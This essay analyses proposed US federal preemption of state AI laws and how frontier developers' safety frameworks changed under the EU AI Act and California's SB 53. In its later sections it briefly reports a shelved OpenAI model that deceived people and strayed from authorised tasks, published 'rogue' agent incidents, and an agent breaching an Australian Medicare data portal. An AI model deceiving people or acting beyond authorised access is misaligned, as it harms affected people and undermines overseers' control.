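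But Congress could create a licensing agency and emergency powers without stopping New York from requiring more audits. Expertise and national security are much better reasons for a federal law than for a ceiling on state rules. The main remaining reason to accept a ceiling is political. Bullock recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and that each sponsor gave up something important to reach the June draft. If Republicans won't vote for safety duties without a ceiling, the realistic alternative may be no federal law.

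### The case for leaving states free to do more

Much of the text of the federal bills came from state laws, which is some evidence that state experiments are useful. But CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, and that those that passed were modest and resembled what companies already did. A federal ceiling would therefore have displaced little in 2026, and the harm it does depends on what states would otherwise pass later. Bullock expects stronger state laws between 2027 and 2029, as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny.

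He considers the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a ceiling could leave the country with a 2026 standard long after the technology had outgrown it. For example, Congress has not changed its consent rule for commercial email since 2003.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger by requiring the Commerce Department to review the minimum content of frameworks every year. The department could then make the standard stricter without a new law, but the bill also lets it decide that no change is needed. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If the department did not act, only Congress could, because the bill's ceiling would stop states from passing their own stricter rules, as they could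 under a floor.

A ceiling may also affect companies that already exceed the minimum. Carmakers offered cleaner cars nationwide when stricter state laws were a real threat, and a permanent ceiling would remove the threat of stricter state laws on AI audits and disclosure. If the bill passed, lawsuits, customers' demands and the possibility of stricter federal rules would still give leading developers reasons to do more.

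Bullock would accept a law whose federal requirements for audits, disclosure and incident reports replaced only state laws on those subjects. He thinks most AI safety advocates would support such a law or stay neutral. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than the June draft did, and Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praising its "narrower preemption". Bringing back the three-year limit and delaying preemption until federal audits had begun would remove two of the main objections.

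### After the November 2026 elections

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. The 2025 executive order was in effect, but it hadn't overridden any state's frontier law. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Some members of the new Congress want stricter regulation, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that the Democrats' gains won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

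The administration has asked for a federal standard that states could not exceed, while the November outlines would let states set stricter rules. Disagreement over the same choice helped to defeat Congress's general privacy bills. The New York and Illinois laws are about to take effect. Each new state law gives Congress more reason to want a single standard, but it also gives that state's representatives a reason to oppose one that would override it.

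## How AI companies' safety practices changed as the laws arrived

Frontier developers have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025 and under California's SB 53 since January 2026. Companies started writing safety frameworks in 2023, so there are about two years of mostly voluntary practice to compare with what came after. Most of the leading frameworks now cover more risks than they used to, but over the same years the leading companies withdrew or weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

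### Who published a framework before the law required one

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones. METR's August 2024 analysis covered only these three. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks. The nine new companies included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, whose framework was then only a draft.

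Most of this growth followed a voluntary pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. No government could punish a company for breaking the promise, but the AI Act had become law in 2024, so companies could also see a legal duty coming. By December 2025, the EU's duty to have a framework had begun and California had passed SB 53, which also requires one, but METR still listed the same twelve companies.

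Some companies still have no public safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* separately lists those that signed the Seoul pledge but haven't published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades nine developers, found no public framework from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai by June 2026. Mistral had signed both the Seoul pledge and the EU's Code of Practice. Companies under the Code send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have an unpublished one.

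Meta and xAI started later than the three leaders and have since gone in different directions. In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with a fuller one that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The new framework describes a two-stage test for cyberattacks. A model that does badly on simple hacking challenges is rated moderate risk or lower, while one that does well moves on to harder challenges. The framework discloses no thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The panel also criticised Meta for giving its board no power over decisions to release a model.

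xAI's framework dates from August 2025, weeks after the EU's duties began, and was still its current one in the 2026 index. It sets numerical limits, which most frameworks lack. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies less than 25 percent of the marks for defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. But xAI doesn't link its numbers to particular safeguards or name anyone who must act when a model exceeds them. The panel judged the limits "effectively non-binding".

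### Anthropic's legal framework and its voluntary policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The table compares the March 2026 update of the compliance framework, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July.

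| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To meet legal duties | To set out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be |
| Harm in view | Large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage | The most extreme harm, such as a threat to human existence |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; AI systems with unintended goals in high-stakes settings; automated research |
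| Models covered | Mainly released models, and some internal uses | All released models, and internal ones that add significant risk |
| How Anthropic decides whether a risk is acceptable | By the likelihood and severity of the harm that could remain after safeguards, with a safety margin | By weighing the remaining risk against the benefits, and sometimes against the risk from competitors' models |
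| Who enforces it | California's attorney general, among others | Anthropic's own board and managers |

The document Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary policy, and only the legal document sets capability thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic had kept cyber operations under assessment in the voluntary policy but removed them in the 2026 rewrite. In April 2026, it announced Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser.

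Anthropic didn't mention harmful manipulation when it summarised the compliance framework in December 2025, but the framework included it by March. Only the EU's Code lists it as a separate risk, so the Code is the most likely reason for the addition.

Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further than either law on models the company uses only internally. It also commits Anthropic to explaining publicly why it thinks a model's benefits justify the risks, which neither law requires in that form.

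Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, not in the separate framework that SB 53 regulates, so withdrawing it probably didn't count as changing that framework. The company had expected the law to stop developers from quietly abandoning commitments. Anthropic openly withdrew the promise, its best-known commitment, eight weeks after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it from doing so.

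### What the 2026 rewrite removed and added

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, 2025). Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry.

If a model could help a team of experts make a new biological weapon, Anthropic commits to extending its existing protections to more uses of the model. It now only recommends that the industry adopt the stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves.

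In place of the old promise, Anthropic added regular Risk Reports, a public list of safety goals called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly leads, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
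- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A single competitor without strong safeguards can release Anthropic from the second commitment. If three competitors have strong safeguards and a fourth doesn't, Anthropic no longer has to match the three. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

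That uncertainty about competitors matters because Anthropic has changed its policy's starting point. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the old policy started with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors act or Anthropic has a clear lead. The old policy would have kept the stronger safeguards in place when nobody could tell what competitors were doing.

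Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must get an outside review only if the model could dramatically accelerate AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version of the report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether both conditions apply. In February the company said its models didn't yet require a review, though it was running trials.

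Four revisions followed by July, which strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints board members, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped giving unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees. The same revision required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version. Anthropic sets its own roadmap goals and grades its own progress on them. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched its planned research projects on unconventional security and finished a study of how data retention could improve its safeguards.

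The rewrite also raised the threshold for automated AI research, just as Anthropic's models were approaching the old one. The earlier policy required a detailed safety argument once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, but added that it was becoming harder to be confident. Two weeks later, version 3.0 changed the threshold to the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

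The new threshold is much higher. In Anthropic's example, if models normally gain the equivalent of nine times as much computing power in a year, they would have to gain the equivalent of about 81 times as much in a year to reach it. A model could replace many junior researchers without speeding up progress that much. Anthropic had given up a promise that it might soon have had to keep, though it was still examining the problem and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

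### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist.

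The second was that governments had acted slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the next safeguards loosely, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

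Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in use. They valued the Risk Reports and preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, because an "escape clause" in the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors did less.

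They still think that dropping the promise makes a dangerous release more likely. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps from regulators. A company that publishes a report admitting the risk is too high, and then defends the release, will probably draw less. They add that a company that blames competition should be campaigning harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the toughest measures Anthropic was proposing, which partly answers them.

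Some experts on the Future of Life Institute panel were harsher. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The episode also makes Anthropic's new commitments harder to rely on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself permanently, though it had always kept the right to revise the policy. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Outsiders should probably assume that its present commitments can be revised too.

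### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' models already create. If it does, it must say so publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than those developers. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule the internal group that reviews safety tests.

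OpenAI was still using that framework when it published its separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. So OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has an older policy of its own and a newer document that follows the law's risk categories. The Midas Project's complaint in September arose from differences between OpenAI's two documents.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework covers manipulation, models with unintended goals, and some internal uses. It also matches dangerous abilities to RAND's five security levels. A model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon requires slightly more than level two, and one that could fully automate AI research requires level four. But Google adopts only the goals of these levels, not RAND's concrete measures. The Future of Life Institute found no provision for an audit and couldn't tell which part of the company could stop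 a release without the executives' agreement.

The panel concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Both companies published new frameworks six to eight weeks after Anthropic's rewrite. Williams and Freund had worried that others would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. The timing makes that possible for Google DeepMind and Meta, but not for OpenAI, whose clause came before Anthropic's change.

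Internal use remains a weak point. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the cancellation.

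No frontier law required OpenAI to hold the model back, because SB 53 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The decision to hold it back is therefore the best recent example of a leading developer doing more than a legal minimum clearly required.

OpenAI's decision to wait is weaker evidence about dangers that customers don't notice. A business that uses an AI agent will quickly object if the agent lies or does things nobody asked for, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. The company was also under unusual legal pressure, since the AI Office was already questioning it and the European Commission had just mentioned recalls.

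OpenAI also began publishing accounts of its agents' misbehaviour, which SB 53 doesn't require. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. But the disclosures were incomplete, as OpenAI's later admission to investigators showed, and they could be slow. An agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government wasn't told until September.

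### Grades before and after SB 53

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, can be roughly compared with the July 2026 edition in two categories that kept the same number of indicators. One grades companies' written frameworks, and the other grades the risk assessments they carried out. The overall grades aren't comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to another category.

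| | Framework, December 2025 | Framework, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D | F |

Anthropic's grade for its framework rose after the company dropped its promise to pause, even though panel members criticised that decision. Its grade for risk assessments fell. Only Meta improved in both categories.

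California and the EU could regulate the five American companies much more easily than the three Chinese ones, so the Chinese companies give a rough idea of what might have happened with less legal pressure. On the index's scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a B is worth 3, the American companies' average framework grade barely changed. The Chinese companies' average rose by about 0.2 points, entirely because Alibaba Cloud's grade rose, although it still had no framework. Average risk assessment grades fell by about 0.3 points for the American companies and 1.1 for the Chinese ones.

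SB 53 therefore had no visible effect on the quality of frameworks in its first five months, though American companies' risk assessments may have held up better. This evidence is weak because the panel gained a member between editions and the graders saw a summary of the American state laws for the first time. Two of the three Chinese companies also didn't answer the institute's questions in 2026, and Chinese companies face different rules and competitors at home.

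### Whether the laws caused the changes

The laws influenced what companies wrote. Anthropic's compliance framework uses California's figures for deaths and damage, and OpenAI's newer framework uses the EU's four categories of risk. The companies would probably not have chosen the same figures and categories on their own.

Publication dates are weak evidence of whether the laws prompted companies to write or revise their frameworks. Anthropic published its compliance framework just before its legal deadline, and xAI published its finished framework just after the EU's duties began. But the five American companies published at least sixteen new or revised frameworks between March 2025 and July 2026, about one a month, so almost any legal date would have fallen close to one.

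The retreat from firm promises began before either law's duties applied. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger before its models reached the current one. In May it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. SB 53 can't have started this trend, which began before California passed it, but the law may have made the later steps easier.

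Companies also relaxed rules that the frontier laws don't cover. From 2024 to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. A legal minimum for catastrophic risk gives companies no obvious reason to do that, but competition for customers and government contracts does. That competition could also explain the weaker promises to pause.

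Signing the EU's Code made no obvious difference to a company's public record. Meta refused to sign, and its framework improved. xAI signed the safety chapter and its grades fell, while Mistral signed the whole Code and received the lowest overall score of the nine companies. Meta still had to obey the Act itself and SB 53, so its improvement doesn't show that the laws had no effect.

Other factors could also explain the improvements. Models became much better at hacking during 2026, which gave companies reason to take more care even without a law. Federal officials also imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, a stronger step than any state has taken under its frontier law. Lawsuits and bad publicity increased at the same time.

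Anthropic's own explanation suggests that it gave up its promise because there was too little regulation. It had expected governments to require strong safeguards from everyone by the time its models became dangerous, and dropped the promise when that looked unlikely. This explanation is convenient for the company, but it is consistent with the promise becoming harder to keep as competitors advanced. If Anthropic had stopped at the legal minimum, it would have had little reason to add Risk Reports or give its trust new powers.

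Nearly all this evidence concerns companies' documents rather than their safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that when companies don't log and justify their changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their legally required frameworks, but not to their voluntary policies. The best-documented improvement in safeguards came earlier, in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and tightened security for its models. Anthropic credits its voluntary policy, which at that time still made such safeguards a condition of release.
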